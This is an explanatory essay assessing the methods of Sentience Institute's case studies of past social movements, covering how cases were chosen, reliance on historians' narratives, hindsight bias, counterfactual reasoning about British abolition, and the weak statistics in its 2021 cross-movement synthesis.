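# How sound are Sentience Institute's historical case studies of social movements?

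## What did Sentience Institute study, and how did it choose its cases?

Sentience Institute is a nonprofit think tank in the United States that studies how societies come to protect beings they once ignored. It started in 2017 within effective altruism, a community that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Its *FAQ* uses "moral circle" for the set of beings a society gives moral consideration, for instance through its laws, and "moral circle expansion" for the growth of that set. Most of the institute's work has concerned farmed animals. Its staff also hope to help later movements for future sentient beings (beings that can feel), and they include artificial minds among these.

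Sentience Institute's staff study past social movements to learn some of what experiments miss. Experiments can isolate a single variable, but they rarely capture how behaviour changes over decades or how people in groups influence one another. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Sentience Institute*, the staff planned case studies of movements such as British antislavery and environmentalism. By mid-2021 they had finished five, none of them on environmentalism.

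*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) examines what led Britain to abolish the transatlantic slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. Jamie Harris, a researcher at the institute, wrote the next two studies. *Social Movement Lessons From the US Anti-Abortion Movement* (2019) covers 1966 to 2019, and *Social Movement Lessons from the US Anti-Death Penalty Movement* (2020) concentrates on 1966 to 2015. The fourth study, on the US prisoners' rights movement, is much shorter than the others because a first look at the literature suggested that animal advocates would learn less from that movement. The fifth is on Fair Trade, the international movement that certifies goods to get poor producers a better deal. *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (Harris, 2021) brings together these five studies and several by other researchers.

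### What a report contains

A typical report opens with a condensed chronology of the movement, followed by an assessment of how far the movement succeeded, a description of its features, and a list of "strategic implications", the institute's term for the lessons about advocacy that it draws from a case study. The chronology is the longest part. Harris (2019), in *How is SI Research Different from Existing Social Movement Literature*, counted 41,216 words in the main text of the antislavery report, of which 25,327 (61%) were history and context and the rest were analysis.

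Harris separated the chronology from the strategic implications because historians often imply causes through the order in which they tell events, whereas scientists report results before they discuss them. In *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, Harris (2021) therefore warned readers not to infer a connection when a sentence about a new law comes just before one about changed behaviour. The separation makes the analysis easier to check, but only up to a point. Harris also wrote that the chronology keeps the events that bear on strategy and leaves out much else, so the researchers have already judged what mattered before the "strategic implications" section begins.

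Anthis and Anthis state some implications more firmly than others. Their list begins with advice to focus more on political campaigns for institutional change than on changing individual consumers. Institutional tactics try to change laws, courts, companies or other organisations rather than individuals' habits. Sentience Institute classifies tactics by their aim rather than the size of their audience, so a mass media campaign for a ballot measure is institutional, but one asking people to change their diets is not. Further down the list, the advice comes with conditions. Anthis and Anthis thought small reforms more likely to build momentum than complacency, at least where advocates present them as steps toward ending the whole institution, advocates do not exaggerate how much the reforms help the victims, and the industry fails to implement them fully.

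### Choosing by comparability

The institute chooses movements mainly for comparability, meaning how closely they resemble the movements that are supposed to learn from them. A poor match can produce what Harris calls false positives, which are patterns that were real in the old movement but do not hold in the new one. Harris's methodology post lists nine features that affect comparability, with two contrasting examples for each.

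| Feature | Closer to the institute's priority movements | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Clear group of beneficiaries | US civil rights | Anti-globalisation |
| Leadership by allies or by beneficiaries | Anti-abortion | US civil rights |
| Control of a territory as the goal | Gay rights | Irish nationalism |
| How recent the events are | Anti-death penalty | British antislavery |
| Power and resources | Fair Trade | Feminism |
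| Location | Climate movement | Landless Workers' Movement |
| Likeness between beneficiaries and audience | Wildlife preservation | Feminism |
| Place of the harmful practice in daily life | Fair Trade | Anti-death penalty |
| New change, or defence or return of an old order | Children's rights | Anti-abortion |

Leadership gets special emphasis because animals cannot campaign, so animal advocacy has to be ally-led, meaning run mainly by people other than its intended beneficiaries. The row on daily life matters because most people eat animal products every day. Buying coffee or chocolate is similarly routine, but very few people have anything to do with an execution.

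Three of the five movements the institute studied appear on the unfavorable side of at least one row of the table. British antislavery is the example of a movement too far in the past, the anti-death penalty movement opposes a practice remote from ordinary life, and the anti-abortion movement wants to return to an earlier state of the law. US civil rights, which the institute did not study, is the good example in the first row. Somebody therefore had to decide which rows mattered most. Harris acknowledged this, describing selection as "a subjective weighting of many factors", including practical ones such as how much evidence is available. Harris did not assign weights to the rows, and another researcher could use the same table to defend a different set of five.

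The weighting had its largest effect on three movements that activists like to cite: US civil rights, gay rights and Indian independence. Harris left them off the institute's priority list, mainly because of the first few rows, though case studies of them might still have some value. Presumably, they scored poorly there because Black Americans, gay people and Indians led those struggles largely on their own behalf, and because India's was a struggle for control of a country.

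Harris offered the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion as a cautionary example. Roger Hallam, one of its founders, claimed in 2019 that successful civil resistance lasts three to six months, and contributors to the group's handbook cited the suffragettes, the US civil rights movement and the Indian independence movement. After three years of intermittent protest, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals. Harris suggested, as one possible explanation, that the group was led by allies but had copied its strategy from movements led by their beneficiaries.

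Matthews (2020) similarly criticized Extinction Rebellion for adopting the "3.5% rule", the idea that a nonviolent campaign wins once about 3.5% of the population takes part. The rule comes from data that the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan assembled, mainly on the overthrow of autocratic governments, and Matthews argued that the rule does not apply to change within liberal democracies. This supports Harris's point that context matters. But the table has no row for the type of government a movement faces, so a movement could pass on all nine features and still be a misleading comparison. Harris did say that the list was incomplete.

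### Did the choice of cases favour a conclusion?

Selection bias is error that arises when the cases or sources someone studies are unrepresentative in a way that affects the conclusion. Advocates who suspect it in each other usually call it cherry-picking. In *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements*, JamesÖz (2025), who works on social movements at the research group Social Change Lab, accused campaigners in general of it and did not name Sentience Institute. JamesÖz noticed that groups with very different strategies all point to successful precedents. Supporters of disruption cite the Freedom Riders, who defied segregation on buses. Supporters of patient local organising cite Ella Baker and the NAACP, and supporters of insider lobbying cite the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights.

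All three precedents come from the American civil rights movement, so choosing the right movement is not enough. An advocate can still choose which historian to follow and which episodes to draw lessons from.

The institute's first report, on the antislavery movement, is the most open to criticism for its choice of movement. Anthis and Anthis justified the choice largely by arguing that studying successful movements can yield "invaluable insights" for modern ones. They also noted that slavery and animal farming both treat sentient beings as property, and that the movements against them both pushed for reforms short of abolition. But studying a successful movement can show only that it used a tactic, and failed movements may have used the same tactic just as often.

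Harris pointed out that most case studies by animal advocacy researchers had looked at successful movements and treated their use of a tactic as evidence for that tactic. Harris's 2019 report on the anti-abortion movement instead starts from the belief that the movement had mostly failed, so its tactics would, on average, be ones to avoid. The later cases also had mixed results. Harris's synthesis describes a prisoners' rights movement that won small improvements but did little to stop the number of prisoners from rising, and a Fair Trade movement whose certified goods make up only a small proportion of global trade.

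Including failures is a real improvement, although a movement labelled a failure may later succeed. The description of the anti-abortion movement as "mostly failed" became much harder to defend in June 2022, when the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had established a constitutional right to abortion. Choosing this movement still counts in the institute's favour, because it suggests the institute wasn't looking for flattering precedents. US animal advocates tend to favour less restrictive abortion laws, and Harris treated their likely discomfort as a reason to study the movement, since one so different might teach something unexpected.

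The defence from comparability also has some support outside the institute. D0TheMath, a commenter on JamesÖz's essay, thought the essay too humble and argued that strategies succeed for identifiable reasons, which lie in the structure of the problem and in a movement's likely allies and enemies. Civil disobedience suited the civil rights movement because the authorities publicly answered peaceful acts with ugly violence, whereas throwing soup at a painting exposes nothing similar. If that is right, researchers should look for comparable cases, but the cases have to be alike in what made the tactic work. Who leads a movement and how recent it is are fairly crude proxies for that.

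JamesÖz recommended literature reviews with inclusion criteria fixed in advance. Harris explained in May 2019, six months before the anti-abortion report, that the institute focused on ally-led movements. But the full table came out on 30 June 2021, the same day as the synthesis and after all five studies. The table is partly a plan and partly an account of choices the institute had already made.

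The selection also favors well-documented movements, though this bias is harder to see from the table. Harris preferred topics that other scholars had covered well, and chose the US for the abortion study partly because the issue was so prominent there and surveys and histories were so plentiful. Movements that fizzled out early leave less of a literature. All five cases were big enough to attract one, so the institute's "failures" don't include movements that fizzled out early. Harris (2019) conceded a version of this in *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?*, writing that researchers are more likely to select cases that seem at the outset to have clear implications for their questions, and that such cases may be unrepresentative.

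The synthesis also included cases that others had chosen. Animal Charity Evaluators began a similar project in 2014 and dropped it while setting its research priorities for 2018. Interns had written its four studies, usually in about three months each. The staff concluded that they could have chosen subjects more strategically and should have made better use of existing literature and consulted more experts. Harris used two of the four studies, on children's rights and environmentalism, in 2021.

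### Whose history?

The institute relies mostly on secondary sources by historians and social scientists. Anthis and Anthis used Adam Hochschild's popular history *Bury the Chains* (2005) as their base because they considered it recent and relatively comprehensive. They supplemented it with several other long histories from various perspectives, and with journal articles, contemporary publications and parliamentary records. They acknowledged that historians disagree about important matters, including the economic value of the slave trade. This disagreement matters for strategy because campaigners deserve less credit for ending the trade if it was already losing value.

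Harris defended the practice by arguing that original archival work would take far longer and that advocates need someone to extract what is useful from existing books. Kelly Anthis went directly to the parliamentary record where historians had not asked the questions an animal advocate would ask. This approach is sensible for a small think tank, but a narrative history built around campaigners contains more about campaigning than about economic factors such as the price of sugar. Several supplementary books may not correct that imbalance if the first book has set the case study's outline.

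Harris was also sceptical of historians' opinions about causes, such as Hal Rothman's claim, made with little direct evidence, that post-war prosperity led to the rise of American environmentalism. Harris's remedy was to collect the hard evidence from such books and form a separate judgment. But a historian's view of what caused an event influences which facts go into the book, so it can still affect a judgment based on those facts.

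Later reports were better protected against simple misreadings of sources. Several scholars of abortion, including the historian David Garrow, gave feedback on the abortion study or checked how Harris had cited their work. Harris made similar arrangements for the death penalty study.

### Hypotheses that nobody wrote down

The institute's researchers start each case study with hypotheses. One is that animal welfare reforms create more momentum than complacency, and Harris gave this as a reason to pay particular attention to incremental reforms in past movements. But Harris explained that because each study touches on so many questions, "we do not formally expound our hypotheses".

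The weakest point in the procedure is the lack of predictions, stated in advance, that a case could have refuted. A long history offers support for many propositions, and a reader who sees only the finished list cannot tell how many ideas the author looked into and dropped, or whether the author would have accepted contrary evidence on the same terms. The institute did give some indication of its interests. It had a public page of "foundational questions" in animal advocacy before its first report appeared, so outsiders could see roughly what it was looking for. In the abortion report, Harris also disclosed an interest in whether animal advocates should align with the left or stay nonpartisan.

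Harris answers that the studies are exploratory. A single case can suggest a theory or raise a question nobody had thought of, and stating every hypothesis in advance would get in the way. For example, the anti-abortion study suggested that an alliance with the leaders of a well-established group might bring a movement substantial resources, as the Catholic Church's support had done. Harris then looked for the same effect in the anti-death penalty movement and found evidence that formal alignment with religious leaders may not bring much support from them or their congregations. The institute published both findings, even though the second counted against the first.

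That fits Sentience Institute's stated policy that a report may include implications its authors currently disagree with, because including only the ones they agree with would mislead readers. The policy deserves credit as a guard against cherry-picking, but it leaves readers with more work than the format suggests. Anthis and Anthis wrote most of their key implications as instructions ("Run a major legislative campaign"), so an activist who copies one into a strategy document may not know that it was meant as one piece of evidence among many.

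### The alternative: a representative sample

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), by contrast, the sociologist William Gamson assembled a representative sample of 53 American voluntary groups that had challenged some part of the status quo between 1800 and 1945. For each group, he recorded various attributes and two kinds of success: whether it won acceptance, and whether it gained new advantages for the people it meant to help.

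The most striking result Harris reported concerned groups that tried to displace their antagonists, Gamson's word for the targets a group tried to influence. Only 12% of these groups gained acceptance and 6% gained new advantages, compared with 62% and 68% of the other groups. The percentages fit a split of 16 displacing groups and 37 others, so only one displacing group gained new advantages. Harris thought correlations this strong were likely to hold elsewhere, but noted that most of Gamson's correlations were weaker and that later scholars disputed the effects of some characteristics.

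A sample like this protects against choosing cases because they are famous or support a particular lesson. It includes obscure groups as well as celebrated ones, and it counts a tactic's failures as well as its successes, so it gives a base rate, which hand-picked successes cannot provide. It does not show why displacing groups did so badly, since their goals may simply have been more ambitious.

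Gamson's sample is an imperfect fit for animal advocacy. His groups were all American, the period ends in 1945, and nobody selected them for any likeness to animal advocacy. With 53 groups to code, a researcher also has to reduce each history to a few categories, which loses detail. Applying the results still requires judgment. For example, advocates would have to decide whether a campaign to end animal farming counts as displacing the farmers before they could learn anything from Gamson's figures.

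Studying more cases does not by itself make a sample representative. Faunalytics' *Tactics From Social Movements* presents research that coded the tactics of nearly 100 movements. This gives advocates more tactics to consider, but the list can still be skewed if famous movements are easier to find. The institute could sample cases at random and still keep them comparable. A researcher could list every ally-led movement in, say, Britain and the United States since 1800, including those that failed, and pick cases from the list at random. Some would be tedious to study, and there would often be few sources.

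## Can a case study show what made a movement succeed?

Even if Sentience Institute had picked its cases at random, each would still show only one course of events. Britain abolished its slave trade during a war with France, and nobody can rerun 1807 without the petitions to see whether the bill still passes. Unlike an experimenter, who can give leaflets to some people and withhold them from others, a historian sees only what happened with all these factors present, and already knows the outcome.

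People can easily mistake an earlier event for the cause of a later one. Harris has described coming across numerous people who all asserted that one change had led to another, and finding that the evidence behind their citations was just the order of events and perhaps an anecdote or two.

### Knowing the ending

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* that people who were told how an event had turned out judged that outcome more likely, whether or not what they were told was true. Being told the outcome also changed which details they considered relevant, and they were largely unaware of the effect. The same bias could affect a researcher deciding which events to keep in a condensed chronology.

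Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of r = .17 between knowing an outcome and the probability people gave it. They called this small. Harris cites this figure and the r = .25 they obtained after correcting for unreliable measurement. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and reported an average effect of .39, measured as the gap between groups in standard deviations. On that scale, the 1991 averages are about .35 and .52, so the two reviews roughly agree.

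Newer attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and an effect of .60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), was a Brazilian study with 431 participants. It found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not, and the combined effect across all its comparisons was only .12.

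These averages may not apply well to case studies. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, which suggests that historians may be less prone to the bias than the averages imply. But the bias could also be stronger in historians, because a historian of abolition has known the outcome for years and has read many books that lead up to it, while a participant in an experiment spends only a few minutes with an outcome.

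Roese and Vohs (2012) explain in their review, *Hindsight Bias*, that narrative history is a difficult case because the bias gets stronger as the story gets better. People also tend to stop at the first plausible cause, and they consider the intentional acts of individuals before impersonal forces such as markets. In a history of abolition, these habits would all favour crediting campaigners such as William Wilberforce, who led the cause in Parliament, over a fall in the price of sugar.

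Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't seem to reduce it much. Harris cites a 1996 experiment by Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell in which neither an advance explanation of the bias nor feedback on participants' own errors reduced it. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), likewise reports that warnings have no discernible effect. Expertise may not help either. The 1991 review linked it to a smaller bias, but the 2004 review used a tighter definition of expertise and found no relation.

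Roese and Vohs recommend countering hindsight bias by explaining how things could have turned out differently. In one study, physicians who gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less of the bias, though some remained. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not, on average, report smaller effects. Still, a historian can use this remedy with little effort. Roese and Vohs suggest stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable.

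### What a counterfactual argument requires

A counterfactual is what would have happened if an event or choice had been different. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that every causal claim implies one. Anyone who says petitions caused abolition is also saying that, other things being equal, Britain would have kept the slave trade without them.

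Historians usually support causal claims by tracing the steps from a cause to an outcome, for example through letters that show why a minister changed position. Lebow thought this worked best when studying individuals who left good evidence of their motives. Even then, tracing the steps may not show how much each cause mattered or whether one would have been enough alone.

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for counterfactual arguments in 1996, and Lebow proposed eight, some adapted from theirs. The table applies both sets to the claim that Britain would not have abolished the slave trade in 1807 without the public campaign.

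| Test | Proposed by | What a historian of abolition would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Both | Does "the campaign" mean the petitions, the boycott or everything? |
| Logical consistency | Both | Does removing the campaign contradict anything else the argument relies on? |
| Plausible enabling conditions | Lebow | What would have prevented the campaign, and would that also have changed Parliament? |
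| Historical consistency | Both | How much other history has to change? |
| Theoretical consistency | Both | Does the claim fit what researchers know about how public pressure affects legislators? |
| Statistical consistency | Tetlock and Belkin | Does it fit the general pattern across similar countries? |
| Projectability | Tetlock and Belkin | Does it make predictions that new evidence could test? |
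| No neglect of combined odds | Lebow | How likely is the whole chain of steps? |
| Interconnected causes | Lebow | What else would have been different without the campaign? |
| Later developments | Lebow | Would Parliament have abolished the trade a few years later anyway? |

The last three are easy to overlook. If an argument needs five steps and each has an even chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only about 3%. Lebow used the Cuban missile crisis to show how causes are connected. It seems reasonable to suppose that Richard Nixon, had he been president in 1962, would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. But he might also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion the year before, and if that had toppled Castro, there would have been no missiles to bomb.

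Lebow illustrated the role of later developments with the Spanish Armada. Two historians argued that Spain could have conquered England in 1588, but that England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon. Similarly, if the campaign against the slave trade brought abolition forward by five years, it spared an enormous number of people, but the lesson is different than if the trade would otherwise have continued indefinitely.

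Lebow doubted that social scientists had theories or statistical laws firm enough for the strictest tests, and he valued counterfactuals mainly for making scholars more open to chance. He and Tetlock tested this effect on foreign policy experts. One group judged how inevitable the course of the missile crisis had been. A second group also saw three points at which it might have gone differently, and a third saw the same points with arguments for their plausibility. The more detail the experts had about the alternatives, the less inevitable the actual course seemed to them.

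Roese and Vohs report that counterfactuals can also make hindsight bias worse when they supply a satisfying cause, as in "if she had trained harder, she would have won the match". "Without the petitions, Parliament would have voted no" has the same form. A historian testing the petitions' importance should also try to imagine Parliament abolishing the trade without them.

### What the institute claims to establish

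Sentience Institute doesn't claim to do this kind of analysis. Harris wrote in the methodology post that the reports focus on "establishing the likely presence of causal factors, rather than their exact contribution". Working out each factor's separate effect would take a lot of time, and Harris thought it usually couldn't be done with much confidence.

This is a sensible limit for a small team, but much of the advice is comparative, such as "Focus more on political campaigns than on consumers." If petitions and boycotts both helped to end the slave trade, an advocate can't tell from that alone which to fund. The advocate also needs some idea of which achieved more for the effort, though not an exact figure for each.

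### Political campaigns or consumer change?

Anthis and Anthis base the antislavery report's first piece of advice, to put political campaigns ahead of consumer change, on three main premises:

1. The British boycott of sugar from the West Indies, which peaked around 1792, never involved more than about 4–6% of the population, and the economic harm did not last.
2. American advocates spent two decades asking consumers to avoid all goods made by slaves, in what became known as the "free produce" movement, and came to regard the effort as relatively ineffective.
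3. The British, American and other antislavery movements succeeded when they put almost all their resources into political goals.

Anthis and Anthis conclude that the British case is "relatively strong evidence against an emphasis on consumer change".

The sugar boycott is surprising evidence for that conclusion. By Anthis and Anthis's account, a small share of the population cut sugar sales by between a third and a half at the boycott's height, because sugar was a luxury that the wealthy consumed most. They call the boycott seemingly successful and think it helped to build the movement. They distinguish it from modern campaigns for veganism because it was brief, concerned a single product and supported a political campaign. This makes it better evidence for their second piece of advice, which is to tie any consumer action to a specific symbol and a political goal. The argument against consumer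 campaigns therefore has to rest mostly on the other two premises.

Political power is also a likely confounder, meaning that it could affect both which tactics people use and whether their movement succeeds. Many of the boycotters were women, who were shut out of formal politics, and Anthis and Anthis suggest that boycotting may have been among the best things they could do. Some Quakers also abstained from goods made by slaves, and the report concedes that their failure may have had more to do with their limited influence than with the tactic. If people with little power relied on consumer tactics while members of Parliament used political ones, the political tactics would look better even if both were equally good.

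Because women were excluded from politics, the boycott took little time away from political work, so it shows little about what happens when advocates have to choose between boycotts and political work. Modern animal advocates can usually do either, and the report's advice is about how they should choose.

The third premise is weaker than it looks because the outcome is a law. Only Parliament could pass the acts of 1807 and 1833, so political activity was bound to come shortly before success, whatever had changed the legislators' minds. The premise shows that advocates needed a political goal, but not how much of their effort should have gone into reaching it.

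### Why did Parliament act in 1807?

The timing makes it hard to separate the effects of the boycott from those of the petitions. About 7% of British men signed petitions against the slave trade around the time the boycott peaked. In 1792 the House of Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the Lords postponed the matter, and the trade continued for another fifteen years. Much happened in those years that had little to do with either tactic.

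The enslaved people of St. Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, won their freedom in 1804 after a long and violent rebellion. Anthis and Anthis report that the colony had produced a third of the world's sugar and had been the largest market for the slave trade. The House of Commons voted for immediate abolition of the slave trade for the first time that year. British planters had borrowed to expand sugar production, expecting to take over France's customers, but Napoleon kept them out of the European market. The rebellion may therefore have weakened the economic case for the slave trade more than any British campaigner did.

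In 1806 Parliament passed the Foreign Slave Trade Act, which its supporters presented as a way to hurt Britain's enemies in the war. The act may have cut the British slave trade by about half, although Anthis and Anthis caution that the trade varied so much that the fall could have been normal. Full abolition of the trade followed within a year. The act is some evidence for institutional tactics over consumer ones, but it is weak evidence for mass campaigning, because its supporters played down their wish to reduce the trade. The report uses "political campaigns" for both quiet manoeuvres in Parliament and petitions with thousands of signatures, and evidence that one works is not necessarily evidence that the other does.

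Emancipation is better evidence for public campaigning. Before the 1832 election, campaigners publicised the candidates' positions on slavery and urged voters to make it a priority, and the new Parliament passed emancipation the following year. But a reform had just extended the vote, which Anthis and Anthis think increased the number of sympathetic members, and a major slave revolt had broken out in Jamaica at the end of 1831.

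Historians have argued for decades about whether Britain would have ended the slave trade without the campaign. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the West Indian economy was in decline and that British industry no longer needed it, which leaves the campaigners a secondary role. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still valuable and growing, so abolition went against Britain's economic interests. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) asks why a campaign formed at all, given that people had objected to slavery long before the 1780s. Brown attributes it in large part to the crisis over American independence, which made slavery a question about Britain's moral standing.

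If Williams is right, the report's advice loses much of its support, because Parliament might have acted without much public pressure. Drescher's account makes the campaign more important, but it doesn't show which tactic worked, because the boycott was only one part of the campaign. Brown's account suggests that a campaign may depend on a political opportunity that advocates cannot create. When they discuss timing, Anthis and Anthis lean towards economic decline as the explanation. They say that abolition succeeded while the volume of the trade was falling, and they use this to advise advocates to act when the main arguments for an industry are weak.

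### How Harris and Anthis changed their views

Two years after the antislavery report, in *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?*, Harris examined how much anyone can learn from a single history by looking at how often historians agree about causes. After a century of work on the First World War, historians had reached no stable agreement on which causes mattered most. Historians of the French Revolution mostly accepted that it had many causes but could not agree on how to rank them. Harris found that too few scholars had rigorously compared the causes of American environmentalism for there to be a consensus or a clear divide.

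Harris concluded that historians struggle to agree on which causes were present, and even more on how much each one mattered. This supports the institute's decision to focus on identifying causes, and counts against advice that depends on ranking them.

Harris also considered the objection that academic historians gain more from challenging an accepted view than from confirming it, so heavily studied topics may produce disagreement even when the evidence is good. Several people at the institute shared this intuition, and Harris inferred that disagreement should reduce trust in historians' assessments more than in the historical evidence itself. This is a fair point, but it helps the institute only a little, because most of its evidence comes from historians' books.

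By the end of the project, Harris placed "significantly less weight" on most individual case studies and more on patterns that recur across movements. Harris had assumed that historians' narratives usually contained enough evidence to justify their confident claims about causes, but came to doubt this after rereading the narratives in light of the psychological research and the theoretical arguments.

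Jacy Reese Anthis, who edited the essay and had co-written the antislavery report, did not discernibly change position on how much weight history deserves. In a companion essay for Sentience Institute, Harris took up the related question of how easily a small group of thoughtful people can change history in the direction they intend. Harris came to think that luck and hard-to-influence decisions mattered more than expected, which makes deliberate change harder. Anthis became slightly more optimistic about deliberate change, partly because historians agreed less than expected that events such as the First World War had been inevitable. Harris and Anthis had read the same material and moved in different directions, which suggests that a reader's prior views can strongly influence what they conclude from it.

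Harris nonetheless defended single cases because weak evidence is still evidence, and often the only kind available. But Harris described British antislavery as "relatively weak evidence" that a major reform makes full abolition easier, even though the order of events fits that lesson well. Anthis and Anthis had used "relatively strong" for their conclusion about consumer campaigns, which rests on a more complicated comparison within the same history. "Relatively weak" seems more appropriate for both conclusions.

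How far weak evidence should move someone depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the lesson is true than if it is false. Suppose an advocate thinks there is an even chance that political campaigns achieve more than consumer campaigns for the same effort. If the history of British abolition is one and a half times as likely if that is true, the advocate should move from 50% to 60%. If the history is equally likely either way, the advocate should stay at 50%. Women could not vote and only Parliament could abolish the slave trade, so much of the record would probably look the same either way.

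## Does comparing several movements make the lessons reliable?

A single case study can't separate a tactic's effect from that of other events at the time, but comparing several movements can help. The war with France may help explain why Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, but it can't explain why another movement succeeded with the same tactic in a different country and century. If a tactic is repeatedly present in successes and absent from failures, coincidence becomes a poor explanation. Harris made this argument in 2019, and the institute tried to act on it in its 2021 synthesis.

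Comparing several movements only protects against coincidences that vary from one movement to the next. If the same confounder affects many of them, adding more movements will repeat the error it causes.

### How Harris scored the movements

Harris used the institute's five studies, two from Animal Charity Evaluators, one on US antislavery by Włodzimierz Gogłoza, and two with a broad international focus, on antislavery and climate change. Harris then scored nine movements, counting British and American antislavery as two, and the American and European campaigns against the death penalty as another two. Harris did not score climate change separately.

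Each movement could receive a score on 43 metrics. Four measure success: changes to institutions, changes to individuals' behaviour, changes in public opinion, and acceptance by the institutions the movement targeted. Harris scored these from 1 to 5, relative to the movement's resources, and a fifth metric is their average. Eight more give Harris's "rough impression" of the share of resources that went to each type of tactic. Most of the rest describe strategic choices, such as whether a movement was confrontational, or come from Gamson's study of American protest groups.

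The scores behind two of the main results are as follows.

| Movement | Average success | Share spent on education and attitude change | Share spent on corporate campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antislavery, UK | 4.4 | 35% | 5% |
| Antislavery, US | 4.1 | 60% | 0% |
| Children's rights, UK, Sweden and New Zealand | 4.0 | 40% | 0% |
| Anti-death penalty, Europe | 4.0 | 45% | 5% |
| Environmentalism, US | 3.1 | 25% | 10% |
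| Prisoners' rights, US | 2.5 | 25% | 10% |
| Fair Trade, Global North | 2.3 | 10% | 20% |
| Anti-death penalty, US | 2.0 | 35% | 5% |
| Anti-abortion, US | 1.9 | 20% | 20% |

To look for patterns, Harris used Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the movements on each of two metrics and measures how closely the rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Harris preferred it to the more common Pearson correlation because it makes fewer assumptions about the data and is less affected by a single extreme value. Harris counted a correlation as significant if p was below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would occur less than one time in twenty if the two metrics were unrelated.

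### What the scores showed

Harris reported four main correlations:

- Movements that spent more of their resources on education and attitude change were more successful.
- Movements that spent more on corporate campaigns and negotiations were less successful.
- Movements that changed institutions more also changed individuals' behaviour more.
- Movements that changed public opinion more also changed individuals' behaviour more.

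Harris described the result on corporate campaigns as weak evidence against the institute's own view that institutional change is more effective, because these campaigns are among the most common institutional tactics. Harris published it anyway and advised animal advocates to diversify beyond corporate campaigns, while noting other evidence that they can be very cost-effective in the short run.

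One metric also allows a more direct check of the institute's view, because it records how far each movement favoured institutional over individual interventions. Its correlation with average success is only about 0.12. Harris reported only significant correlations, reasoning that a sample this small will miss many real effects, and that is a good reason not to read 0.12 as a refutation. But the correlation doesn't support the advice to move resources from diet change to institutions. That advice is based on the separate histories, such as the failure of the American "free produce" campaign to attract many followers.

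A metric for whether credible professional groups led a movement's early advocacy has a correlation of about 0.55 with success. That is in the direction Harris expected, but it is too weak to be statistically significant with only nine movements. Harris still recommended starting with professionals, based on comparisons between different phases of the same movement and between antislavery in Britain and in America.

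### How many of the results could be chance?

Running many statistical tests makes some chance results look significant, a problem called multiple testing. Two days after the synthesis appeared, a reader, Michael St. Jules, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether Harris had adjusted for it. Harris had not, and replied that this was "exploratory analysis", for which adjusting is uncommon. The institute's staff had discussed at length whether to use statistics at all with so few data points.

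Suppose a researcher runs 40 independent tests and none of the effects is real. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the tests will produce two false positives on average (40 × 0.05). The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below 0.00125.

St. Jules assumed that there had been at least 40 tests and thought that adjusting for them would very likely leave nothing significant. The scores in the table support this. Success has a correlation of about −0.70 with corporate campaigns and about 0.70 with education. Both have a p-value of roughly 0.035, which is nearly thirty times the threshold corrected for 40 tests.

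Nobody outside the institute knows how many tests there were. The 43 metrics make 903 possible pairs, and Harris said only that not all of them had been tested. Comparing average success with each of the 38 metrics that don't measure success would take 38 tests, so 40 is a reasonable guess. St. Jules asked for the number and suggested publishing the share of tests that were significant. A share well above 5% would suggest that some of the results were real. Harris didn't reply to either point.

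The tests were not independent either, as St. Jules acknowledged, so the 87% is only an illustration. The first two findings are nearly the same finding, because the shares of resources add up to 100% and the movements that spent most on education nearly always spent least on corporate campaigns (the correlation between the two shares is −0.94). An advocate cannot tell from the scores whether education helped, corporate campaigns hurt, or neither.

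A small sample also makes modest effects hard to detect. With ten movements, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at 0.05, and with nine it has to reach about 0.70. Under the Bonferroni threshold it would need to be around 0.9. If the true correlation between some tactic and success is 0.4, which would be well worth knowing, a study of this size will usually miss it. When such a study does detect it, the estimate will be far too high, because only an overestimate would be significant.

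The two findings about individuals' behaviour rest on even less evidence. Harris gave no behaviour score to the prisoners' rights movement or to either of the movements against the death penalty, presumably because ordinary people don't run prisons or carry out executions. That leaves six movements. St. Jules recommended tests based on reshuffling the data, which tend to be more accurate for small samples, and with six movements it is easy to check every possible shuffle. One in fifteen shuffles of the public opinion scores matches the behaviour scores as well as the real order does (p = 0.067). For institutional change and behaviour, the proportion is exactly one in twenty, which does not meet a rule that p must be below 0.05.

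Harris's defence is fair for exploratory work, which is meant to find ideas worth testing. Harris also described the statistics as only one input and warned that some recommendations had relatively weak support. But as St. Jules pointed out, an idea drawn from nine movements needs testing on different ones, and the synthesis already presented the correlations as reasons to change strategy. Harris told St. Jules that the corporate finding had changed Harris's own view only a little. That seems about right, and advocates who read the recommendation should change their views no more than Harris did.

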